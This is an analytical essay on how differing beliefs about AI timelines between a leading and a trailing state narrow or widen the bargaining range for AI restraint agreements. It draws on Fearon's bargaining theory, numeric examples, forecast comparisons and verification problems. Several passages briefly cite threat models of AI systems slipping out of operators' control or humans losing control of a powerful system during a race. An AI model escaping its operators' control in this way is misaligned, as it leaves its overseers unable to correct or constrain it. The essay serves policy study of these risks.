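# Mismatched beliefs about AI timelines between states as an obstacle to agreement

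## What states are negotiating over, and what an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a person's or government's probability distribution over when a stated level of artificial intelligence will arrive, if ever. It gives the probability of arrival by 2028, for example, or by 2035 or 2060. Governments discussing limits on the most capable AI have different timelines, which affects how much each thinks a limit is worth.

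Suppose two states are negotiating a restraint agreement, which would limit, slow or pause the development of the most capable AI. The draft bars both from training models above a fixed size and requires each to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. State A leads in AI, and its leaders see an 80 percent chance that decisive AI will arrive within the agreement's term. Decisive AI would give whoever first has it a lasting advantage in power over rivals. State B trails, and its leaders put the chance at 10 percent. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, over decades. A's leaders therefore think the draft concerns who will be the strongest power for a long time to come, while B's leaders see it as a restriction on a promising industry that also requires them to admit foreign inspectors.

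The two governments could agree on the meaning of every clause and still value the draft very differently. A may refuse to sign because it expects to win the race, while B may accept if the terms are good enough. The two valuations together determine whether any terms exist that both would prefer to no deal, and a gap in timelines can shrink or widen that set of terms.

### AGI, superintelligence and decisive AI

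Forecasters usually give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or for superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability, rather than for decisive AI. Neither term has an agreed test. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the editors let each author define AGI separately. Most of the definitions described a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at least as well as a human and with some autonomy, but they differed on how wide the range was and how much autonomy the system had.

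Superintelligence has a stricter definition. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to come first and want a halt to begin before any AGI can automate AI research.

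American official usage has since made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. An executive order of September 2026, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". Under the clause quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers whatever federal law already calls AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set. Software that recommends films would qualify. President Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Until Washington settles on one, an American proposal about "SI" could concern either a machine that outthinks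 everybody or an ordinary product, and a timeline for the first would not apply to the second.

AGI and superintelligence refer to what a system can do, while decisive AI is defined by its effect on the balance of power between rivals. A government can therefore expect AGI in 2029 without expecting decisive AI to ever arrive.

### When, who, and whether

Disputes over AI timelines often mix three disagreements, and each responds to different evidence.

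An AI timeline, in the strict sense, is a belief about when AI will reach a given level, but people mean different things by it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several: the time until a system with certain abilities exists, until it affects the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, or until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart, and a diplomat who says "ten years" may mean any of them.

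States also hold beliefs about who will build the critical system first, and these depend partly on when they expect it to arrive. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), part of a regular series from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the gap at about four months on one index of capabilities, but adds that the index arguably understates it. A lead of that size matters a great deal if the critical system arrives next year, but is a poor guide to who will build it if it arrives in 2045. Theft could also shrink the lead. In November the same group judged that China could probably steal the training recipe of a very advanced American model trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. The builder is also unlikely to be a state.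 In October 2026, forecasters on the online platform Metaculus gave an 87 percent chance that the first AGI would come from a group inside a for-profit corporation and an 11 percent chance that it would come from a government project, though only about a hundred people had answered each question.

The remaining disagreement is about whether any level of AI is decisive. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, however much richer and better armed it became. Someone who agrees can expect AGI very soon and still see no advantage worth racing for.

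Whether a decisive level of AI exists and whether it will arrive within the term are separate questions, and evidence can affect the answers differently. Suppose B's leaders see a 10 percent chance that a decisive level exists and arrives within the term. They might be certain that such a level exists and give 10 percent to its arrival within the term. Or they might give 20 percent to its existence and, if it exists, 50 percent to its arrival within the term. A run of startling test results should raise the estimate a good deal in the first case. In the second, it can at most double the estimate, because the main doubt is about power between states, and test scores are weak evidence about that. If A presents benchmark results to B, they are therefore more likely to persuade B's leaders in the first case.

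### How far apart the forecasters are

Governments that look to experts for a timeline will find that the experts disagree too. Three sets of forecasts from 2026 show how widely they disagree, if the dates are read together with the definitions.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel considered when an AI system would be on commercial sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay that date.

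The AI Futures Project forecasts something narrower. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) kept that milestone in August. By November the group had turned to a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Metaculus asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and asks the same about the first "general" one.

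| Forecast | Milestone | Central estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI on sale that beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear at the time |
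| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI, publicly announced | September 2027 | None |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, publicly announced | November 2030 | None |

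Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 in the table's third column arises because the dates answer different questions. A company could prefer AI to its programmers years before any product beats the best lawyers, accountants and architects at an affordable price, so the same forecaster could consistently believe both dates.

The milestones also differ in how visible they would be to outsiders. An Automated Coder could exist inside one company without any outsider knowing, and it may be the milestone that matters most to a rival government. The Metaculus questions require a public announcement, and the Forecasting Research Institute's requires a product on the market and agreement about it from most of a panel.

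Conditions matter just as much. The headline date of 2050 holds only if the panel's majority comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that 80 percent. Half of 80 is 40, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 percent than 50. They put a quarter of the conditional probability before the end of 2039, which makes about 20 percent overall. (Multiplying a panel's medians is rough, but good enough to show the direction.)

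Since an update in August, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the group had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments slowing progress, and some of its forecasters assumed that none would. To judge what an agreement is worth, a state must estimate what would happen without one, so a forecast that assumes no slowdown is more useful to a negotiator than one that already allows for a future treaty or regulation. The other two sources set no such condition, so an expectation that somebody will slow progress may have pushed their dates later.

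Even after these corrections, a real disagreement remains, and the forecasts are changing quickly. In November METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of an acceleration as large as the one Eli Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's report at under 4 percent. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group published in a hurry and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Mowshowitz, who agrees with the direction of the change, still puts the chance of such a system in 2027 under 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

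The Metaculus median for weakly general AI has also moved, from June 2028 in an earlier 2026 copy of the list to September 2027 in the October copy. The expert panel answered in April and May, before most of this, and its short-range forecasts already looked cautious. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR recorded a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The panel would probably give earlier dates today, though nothing suggests it would give 2027.

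For an agreement, the share of a forecast's probability that falls within the term matters more than the median. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but he gave 10 percent to a date before June 2027 and another 10 percent to a date after October 2070. Suppose an agreement runs from 2027 to the end of 2034. In the August update, Brendan Halstead gave 80 percent to an Automated Coder by January 2035. By the arithmetic above, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would give well under 20 percent to AGI, as they define it, by the same date. The comparison is loose because neither milestone is decisive AI, but A's 80 percent and B's 10 percent are about as far apart as these estimates, which serious forecasters published within a few months of each other.

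### The agreements on offer

Proposals for what states might agree on run from the modest to the drastic:

- An incident channel gives officials on each side someone to call when an AI system causes harm or slips out of its operators' control. The US–China talks of 2026 took up this kind of measure.
- A testing exchange lets states share methods for finding dangerous abilities in new models, and perhaps some of the results.
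- A limit on training caps the computing power that anyone may use to make a single model.
- A pause stops the development of the most capable models for a set period or until some condition holds.

The case for an incident channel hardly depends on AI timelines. Today's systems already cause incidents, the channel costs little, and even a government that expects nothing dramatic from AI has reason to want a working hotline. The case for a testing exchange depends on timelines somewhat more. Each side reveals something about its own models by taking part, and a government that expects decisive AI soon will see more danger in that, but also more value in the tests.

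The value of limits and pauses depends mostly on the timeline. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps that go into making a model) and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 top-end AI chips, about half a million dollars' worth in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The upper threshold is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took roughly four times as much computation. A signatory's companies would have to give up some products from the first day, and the restrictions might continue for decades, since the halt is to last until superintelligence can be developed safely. In return, the signatory would get protection from a system that B believes has a one in ten chance of appearing within the term.

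Timelines also affect how long a government is willing to wait before it signs an agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that chips will spread and that AI will speed up its own development, and some such changes could make reliable verification unachievable. A government that wants restraint and expects decisive AI by 2030 has to treat every year of talks as a loss, while one that expects gradual change can see little harm in adjourning until next year.

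## How different timelines shrink or widen the room for a deal

The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. Its edges depend on each side's no-deal value, which is what that side expects to get if the talks fail. The usual way of working out how far a gap in timelines moves those edges comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when they could settle beforehand and avoid the losses of war.

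### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute a territory that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes all of it. Fighting also causes losses of c<sub>A</sub> to A and c<sub>B</sub> to B, measured as shares of the territory. On average, war gives A p − c<sub>A</sub> and B 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub>. A is better off with any settlement that gives it more than p − c<sub>A</sub>, and B is better off with any that gives A less than p + c<sub>B</sub>, so both prefer any settlement between those two points to war. That range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> wide, so the losses from fighting create the room for a settlement.

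In Fearon's example, two players divide $100. They can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less the $20), so neither will accept less than that, and any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

Beliefs can close this range. If each player is sure that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Even if each player puts its own chances at only 70 percent, the range shrinks to a single point, an even split, because war is then worth $50 to each. In general, if A puts its chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, the range narrows by p + r − 1 as a share of the prize, which is the amount by which their combined confidence exceeds 100 percent.

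The result rests on some conditions that Fearon thinks usually hold. The states must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about its value, and neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. The thing in dispute must also be divisible, though states can often get around this with money or concessions on other matters, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Politics sometimes gets in the way. A quarrel over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon doubts that anyone thought of having the two candidates take turns. A restraint agreement is easier to divide because negotiators can set a limit on training at any level, phase it in, or trade it against chip exports.

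### When the alternative is a race

If talks on AI fail, both countries will probably keep building. Fearon's later articles cover situations closer to this one. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) deals with talks whose failure leaves the parties not cooperating, rather than fighting. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), two states decide how much to arm and can save by limiting the competition. Their arms matter even without a war, because they influence how the states' other disputes turn out.

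For AI, the probability of victory becomes the share of power a state expects to hold after the race, and the cost of fighting becomes the cost of racing, which includes danger as well as money. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race could set off a war or end with humans losing control of the AI they have built. They argue that a race would speed up the automation of weapons, leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and make the balance of power harder to judge, so two states could go to war with both expecting to win.

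Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake. A government that expects AI to be decisive puts the stakes so high that even an enormous bill for data centres is small by comparison, while the same bill looks heavy to a government that sees AI as an ordinary industry. The expense is therefore least likely to restrain the side that expects the most from winning.

The analogy with war is weakest in assuming that racing is wasteful. Fearon's argument that a settlement always exists requires war to be wasteful, which it is unless states enjoy fighting. But racing to build AI produces things that people want, such as medicines, software and tax revenue. A government may also think that speed makes everybody safer. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can't tell what their rivals can do,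 and that a faster and more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage disagrees in the same volume, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as the systems improve. If both governments side with Kreps, a restraint agreement has no benefit for them. They are then in a deadlock, where no deal is better for both than carrying on. Fearon thinks scholars wrongly assume that deadlocks are common before wars.

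A long timeline can make a deal easier or harder to sustain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose in each round between measured and accelerated development until one reaches AGI. Until then, each country earns something from its existing AI in every round, and these earnings matter more the less likely AGI is in any one round. The paper lists a low chance of AGI among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but under its inequality, this depends on the earnings. If the countries fix their strategies at the start, and a country earns more by accelerating alone than by holding back with its rival, a distant AGI makes restraint harder to sustain, because the lost income is most of what is at stake. If the countries can instead punish a breach by racing from then on, a distant AGI makes restraint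 easier, provided that joint restraint earns more than a joint race.

B's leaders, who expect gradual change, are in this position. They may well think that restraint would lose them more in products than it would save, which in Fearon's terms would make their c<sub>B</sub> negative. This problem could arise even if A agreed with them about the timeline, so the example below first sets costs to zero and adds them later.

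### The two-state example in numbers

In the earlier example, leader A sees an 80 percent chance that decisive AI arrives within the agreement's term, and laggard B sees a 10 percent chance. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and aren't estimates of any real government's beliefs. The stakes total 1, and without decisive AI each side holds 0.5. If decisive AI arrives, both governments expect A to end up with 0.7 and B with 0.3. They disagree only about how likely decisive AI is to arrive within the term.

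A's no-deal value is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, and B's is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48. Together they expect 1.14 from a race worth only 1 in total, so no division satisfies both unless their combined racing costs exceed 0.14. If racing costs each side 0.1, A will accept any share above 0.56 and B will accept any deal that leaves A with less than 0.62. That range is 0.06 wide, compared with 0.2 if the two governments shared a timeline.

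The general formula takes a few lines. Write q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> for the probabilities that each side gives to the arrival of decisive AI within the term, s for the leader's share now, and w for its share if decisive AI arrives. Then:

- A's no-deal value is s + q<sub>A</sub>(w − s).
- B's no-deal value is (1 − s) − q<sub>B</sub>(w − s).
- The sum is 1 + (q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>)(w − s).

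Here (q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>)(w − s) is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. It plays the same role as p + r − 1 in Fearon's model. Two governments can be jointly overconfident even when they agree on who would probably win, if the likely winner expects the contest to be settled soon and the likely loser doesn't.

In the formula, a disagreement about timing is harmless if the two probabilities are equal, because the term is then zero, whether both are 80 percent or both are 10 percent. A shared short timeline gives the leader a stronger claim (0.66 of the stakes instead of 0.52) but doesn't narrow the range.

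The term is also zero if w equals s, that is, if nobody expects the arrival of decisive AI to favour either side. Similarly, Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that AI developers know so little about who would gain from a given arrangement that they should find it easier to agree on one than better-informed successors would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar in a model where a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. When both are nearly certain about what it takes to build it, the frontrunner grows confident and the laggard desperate. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under more conditions, because neither can be sure that racing would succeed. The paper is a preprint, and its model assumes both sides share the same uncertainty, so it supports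 the point about w better than it supports any claim about mismatched timelines.

The assumption that A and B agree about who would win matters a great deal. Suppose instead that each government expects to be the one holding 0.7, and both give 80 percent to decisive AI. Each now values the race at 0.66, and the sum is 1.32. If both gave 10 percent, the sum would be only 1.04. When rivals are both confident of winning, a shared short timeline does more damage than the original mismatch did, because both expect the contest they disagree about to come soon. This is Fearon's case of mutual optimism, and the timeline determines how much the optimism matters.

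Attitudes to risk could change all these figures. A's 0.7 might mean a guaranteed 70 percent of the stakes, or a 70 percent chance of everything and a 30 percent chance of nothing. A cautious government would value the gamble at less than 0.7, so its no-deal value would fall and the range of possible deals would widen. Fearon points out that if both sides dislike risk, they would both prefer some settlement to war, even if the fighting itself did no harm.

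The example has no bargaining range only when each government relies on its own beliefs. If both used the actual chance of decisive AI arriving within the term, their no-deal values would sum to 1 and any positive cost of racing would open a range. Fearon makes the same argument about war. He says rational states should realise that a settlement both would prefer exists, even if they see none when they use their own estimates. A's leaders can accept this and still reject the deal if they think B's figure is the mistaken one. Whether they can rationally keep thinking so depends on the common prior assumption, under which rational parties differ only because they have different information.

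### What the leader wants in return

A restraint agreement that freezes the present balance gives A 0.5. Since A expects 0.66 from racing, it will refuse a freeze unless the race itself would cause it losses of more than 0.16. B expects 0.48 from racing, so it will accept a freeze even if the race would cause it no losses. A demands the same compensation whatever B believes, but the amount B will concede depends on its own estimate. If B shared A's 80 percent estimate, it would expect 0.34 from racing and would give up as much as 0.16 to avoid the race, which is the amount A asks for. At its actual estimate of 10 percent, B will give up at most 0.02.

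The mismatch therefore obstructs a deal when A asks B to pay. B's leaders would see an American-style offer to stop now in return for payment as a charge for protection against something they think probably won't happen. They might quickly sign an agreement that required no payment.

### When the laggard has the shorter timeline

If the beliefs are swapped, A, still the leader, sees a 10 percent chance of decisive AI within the term, and B sees an 80 percent chance. A's no-deal value falls to 0.52 and B's to 0.34, for a total of 0.86. Any deal that gives A between 0.52 and 0.66 is then better for both than racing, even if racing is free. The two timelines are as far apart as before, but the difference now creates a range of acceptable deals instead of eliminating one.

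The deal works like insurance. B fears a loss that A thinks unlikely, so A can give up its chance of a decisive win in return for compensation that seems generous to A and small to B. Even a plain freeze gives A only 0.02 less than it needs to accept.

| Chance of decisive AI within the term | A's no-deal value | B's no-deal value | Sum | Combined racing costs needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
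| A 80%, B 10% | 0.66 | 0.48 | 1.14 | More than 0.14 |
| Both 80% | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 | Any above zero |
| Both 10% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 | Any above zero |
| A 10%, B 80% | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.86 | None |

The table suggests that bringing the two sides' timelines together doesn't always help them reach an agreement. In the top row, persuading either side to adopt the other's estimate removes the obstacle. In the bottom row, it would shrink the room for a deal by 0.14. Showing A's leaders convincing evidence that decisive AI was close would lead them to demand more in return for signing, though there might be other good reasons to show it to them. Whether a gap in timelines is an obstacle depends on which side is ahead and which side expects the critical system sooner.

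### Losses that fall on both sides

The example so far assumes that the race only moves power from one side to the other. But many people who expect decisive AI soon also think that rushing to build it could cause a disaster for everyone, such as losing control of the system. To include this risk, let k be each side's average loss if a race ends in decisive AI, counting the chance that nothing goes wrong. A's no-deal value becomes 0.66 − 0.8k and B's becomes 0.48 − 0.1k. The sum is 1.14 − 0.9k, which drops below 1 once k passes about 0.16.

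Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers that asked somewhat different questions. If each side's loss in a catastrophe equaled the entire stakes, k would be 0.15 and the range would stay just closed. A slightly worse catastrophe would open it. Roussel and colleagues allow the loss to exceed anything a state could win, since extinction would be a greater loss than that.

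B's 10 percent estimate means that the shared loss barely registers in Beijing, London or wherever B's capital happens to be. When k is 0.16, it takes 0.128 off A's no-deal value and 0.016 off B's. Nearly all of the movement comes from A. A's no-deal value with the loss included is s + q<sub>A</sub>(w − s − k), so the effect of a short timeline on the leader depends on whether k is larger than w − s:

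- If the shared loss is smaller than the leader's advantage, a shorter timeline makes A want to race, and a higher q<sub>A</sub> narrows the range.
- If the shared loss is larger, a shorter timeline makes A want restraint, and a higher q<sub>A</sub> widens the range.

B's shorter timeline widens the range in both cases, because B expects to lose power and suffer the catastrophe as well.

Here the changeover comes at k = 0.2, beyond which A would accept a plain freeze with no compensation. Several models of an AI race depend on a similar comparison. In the single-round version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from speeding up alone exceeds the shared cost of a risky AGI. When the cost is larger, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the countries need some way to trust each other to choose restraint.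 Root (2026) reports in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation. These models leave out mismatched beliefs about timelines. Abraham and colleagues, for example, give both countries the same beliefs and make AGI certain to arrive.

Some writers doubt that A could consistently believe in a large advantage and a small shared loss. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind racing, above all that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent defeat might start a war to prevent it, and a system powerful enough to defeat a great power would be hard for its own makers to control. In the example, this means that w and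 k rise together. That seems right, so the 0.14 gap isn't the whole of A's calculation, but it doesn't establish that k exceeds w − s. Someone who thinks that control is a solvable engineering problem and that nuclear rivals will back down can believe in a large advantage without believing in a large shared loss.

Even a large k has a limited effect once each side expects the other to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a series of investment decisions and finds a "suicide region", where competition pushes firms to build and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a net loss. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether it or its rival won, so the risk doesn't affect its choice between racing and letting the rival race alone. The paper calls this the cancellation effect. It proposes sharing the winner's prize as a remedy, which would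 bring w closer to s in the example.

This is consistent with the arithmetic above. A shared loss makes having no deal worse for both states, which widens the range of deals they would accept. It does much less to stop a state from breaking a deal that it thinks its rival is already breaking. That is a commitment problem, and it would remain even if both governments had identical timelines.

### Who pays for inspection

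Any agreement that limits training also needs checking, which uses up part of what the agreement saves. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that AI is unusually hard to check. Nuclear technology depends on visible facilities with few other uses, but military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Brundage is more hopeful about checking the most advanced systems. He suggests that countries could account for how they use nearly all their large stocks of computing power, leaving too little unexplained to matter.

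Write i<sub>A</sub> and i<sub>B</sub> for what inspection costs each side. A deal now exists if

c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub> + (q<sub>A</sub> + q<sub>B</sub>)k > (q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>)(w − s) + i<sub>A</sub> + i<sub>B</sub>.

The left side is what an agreement saves, and the right side is the obstacles to one. With k at 0.16 and no other losses from racing, the range that the shared loss reopened is only 0.004 wide, and almost any inspection would close it.

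If the shared loss is larger, with k at 0.3, and there are still no other racing costs, A's no-deal value is 0.42 and B's is 0.45. Both then prefer a plain freeze, which is worth 0.50 to each before inspection. Inspection costs of 0.06 on each side reduce that to 0.44, which A still accepts. B refuses because the inspection costs are larger than the benefit it expects from the freeze, although it doesn't object to the limit on training. B's leaders would accept inspection costs of up to 0.40 if they shared A's 80 percent estimate, but only up to 0.05 at their own estimate of 10 percent.

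A deal is still possible if A compensates B. A can give up between 0.01 and 0.02 of its half and leave both sides better off than racing would. The leader now compensates the laggard, whereas without any shared loss A demanded compensation. Brundage mentions some forms the compensation could take, including early access to the commercial benefits of AI, and he would also make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. Cutting off B's chips if it stays outside the deal lowers its no-deal value instead of raising what it gets from a deal.

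Fearon's 1998 article suggests that the state that loses less from having no agreement would get better terms in such a negotiation, because it can hold out longer. If A's leaders expect a catastrophe within a few years and B's expect slow growth, that state is B. Either government could also get better terms by appearing more patient than it is, and each has private information it could misrepresent to do so. B's leaders know better than A's how much inspections would burden B, and A's leaders know better than B's how close A's companies are to a dangerous system.

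## What governments hide about AI progress, and why

If two governments disagree because each knows things the other doesn't, they could share what they know. A's officials could describe how close A's companies are to a dangerous system, B's could describe their own programme, and the two could work out a joint estimate. Fearon points out that rational states have a motive to do this, since a shared estimate would help them find settlements that both prefer to conflict. A lack of information therefore can't block a deal unless something also stops the governments from sharing it. Fearon's explanation is that each also wants good terms, which gives it an incentive to hide or distort the facts when that could get it a better deal. Its rival knows this and discounts what it says.

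### Why costless statements change nothing

In Fearon's model, one state makes a demand without knowing how much its opponent would lose by fighting, and the opponent either accepts the demand or fights. A larger demand gains more if the opponent accepts it, but also makes war more likely. If the demanding state's own losses from war would be small enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

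Fearon then lets the opponent speak first and say what it would fight for, which it can do without giving anything up. He proves that this changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. If some statement led to a smaller demand, every opponent would make it, whether or not it meant to fight, and the demanding state would learn nothing from it. The proof assumes that the demanding state doesn't choose among demands at random, though Fearon suspects the result holds even if it does. He also accepts that statements can be informative between states that deal with each other repeatedly on similar matters and have reputations to protect.

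The two-state example works the same way if B's timeline is private. Suppose racing would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, A sees an 80 percent chance of decisive AI, and A can make one final offer. B may be a sceptic who sees a 10 percent chance and would accept a share for A of up to 0.62. Or B may secretly share A's estimate and accept up to 0.76. B's diplomats will say "10 percent" in both cases, so A learns nothing from the statement. A can ask for 0.62 and be sure of a deal, or ask for 0.76 and risk a refusal, which would leave it with 0.56 from a race. The larger demand is better on average if A sees more than a 30 percent chance that B is bluffing. But if A makes that demand and B was honest, the talks fail, even though both governments would have preferred any share for A between 0.56 and 0.62 to a race.

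Secrets about AI progress are probably harder to bargain around than the secrets in Fearon's model. Fey and Ramsay's *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* presents results that hold whatever procedure the negotiators follow. When states are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, some procedures always avoid war. When they are unsure about each other's strength and the costs of war are low, every procedure that lets either side walk away leaves some chance of war. How close A is to decisive AI is information about strength, because it affects what a race is worth to both A and B. Fey and Ramsay find that a subsidy from a third country or an international organisation could still make a peaceful settlement possible.

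### Japan and Russia in 1904

Fearon's example of hidden strength is the Russo-Japanese War. Russia's leaders thought their forces would almost certainly beat Japan's, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances summed to well over 100 percent. Japan had offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria throughout 1903. The Tsar's government saw a war in Asia as an expensive distraction, but it conceded little because it didn't think Japan would dare to attack.

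Japan had better information than Russia. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army that few foreigners had seen fight. They could not share this, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

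A leader in AI would face the same difficulty. The best way to convince B's experts that a dangerous system is near would be to let them examine an unreleased model and its training method, but that would help B build one. *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Green and Long, describes this trade-off for secret weapons and finds that states are more willing to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it by other means, or if the rival may not be able to counter it. A secret training method is a poor candidate for disclosure because a rival that learns it can use it.

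Fearon is cautious about how much hidden strength explains. He had worked out the theory for states that conceal their willingness to fight, but not for states that conceal their capabilities. If secrets about strength often mattered, leaders should sometimes have taken a rival's firmness as a sign that they had overrated their own chances, but he knew of no crisis in which this had clearly happened. He suggests that leaders' limited ability to understand a complicated world may matter more than private information about military power. The same could be true of AI timelines, so even complete openness might leave much of the gap between A and B in place.

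### What is private about AI

Companies hold most of the facts that a foreign government would want, most obviously the abilities of their unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying the report, describes the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

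A proof is better evidence than an announcement because mathematicians anywhere can check it. But it doesn't show how much of the work humans did, how many attempts failed, or what the computing cost. B's experts could accept every proof and still not know whether the model that produced them can do AI research.

How much AI is speeding up AI research matters most for a short timeline, and it is harder for outsiders to see. Earlier the same month, METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up preceded a shift of about three years in Lifland's forecast, so a government without access to such figures could easily be wrong by years. Companies choose which figures to publish. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve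 Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a repost of uncertain reliability. A laboratory's figure for the share of its research that AI now does would be harder to interpret, because the laboratory decides what counts as research and how much human help to allow.

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) argues that states have strategic reasons to conceal the models, tasks and standards they use to evaluate AI for diplomacy, intelligence and security. Commercial and contractual pressures also discourage developers from disclosing failures in classified settings. Governments also keep their stocks of computing power secret. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. To show that it had no undisclosed system, it might have to let others track large amounts of computing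 power across the country to rule out secret data centres.

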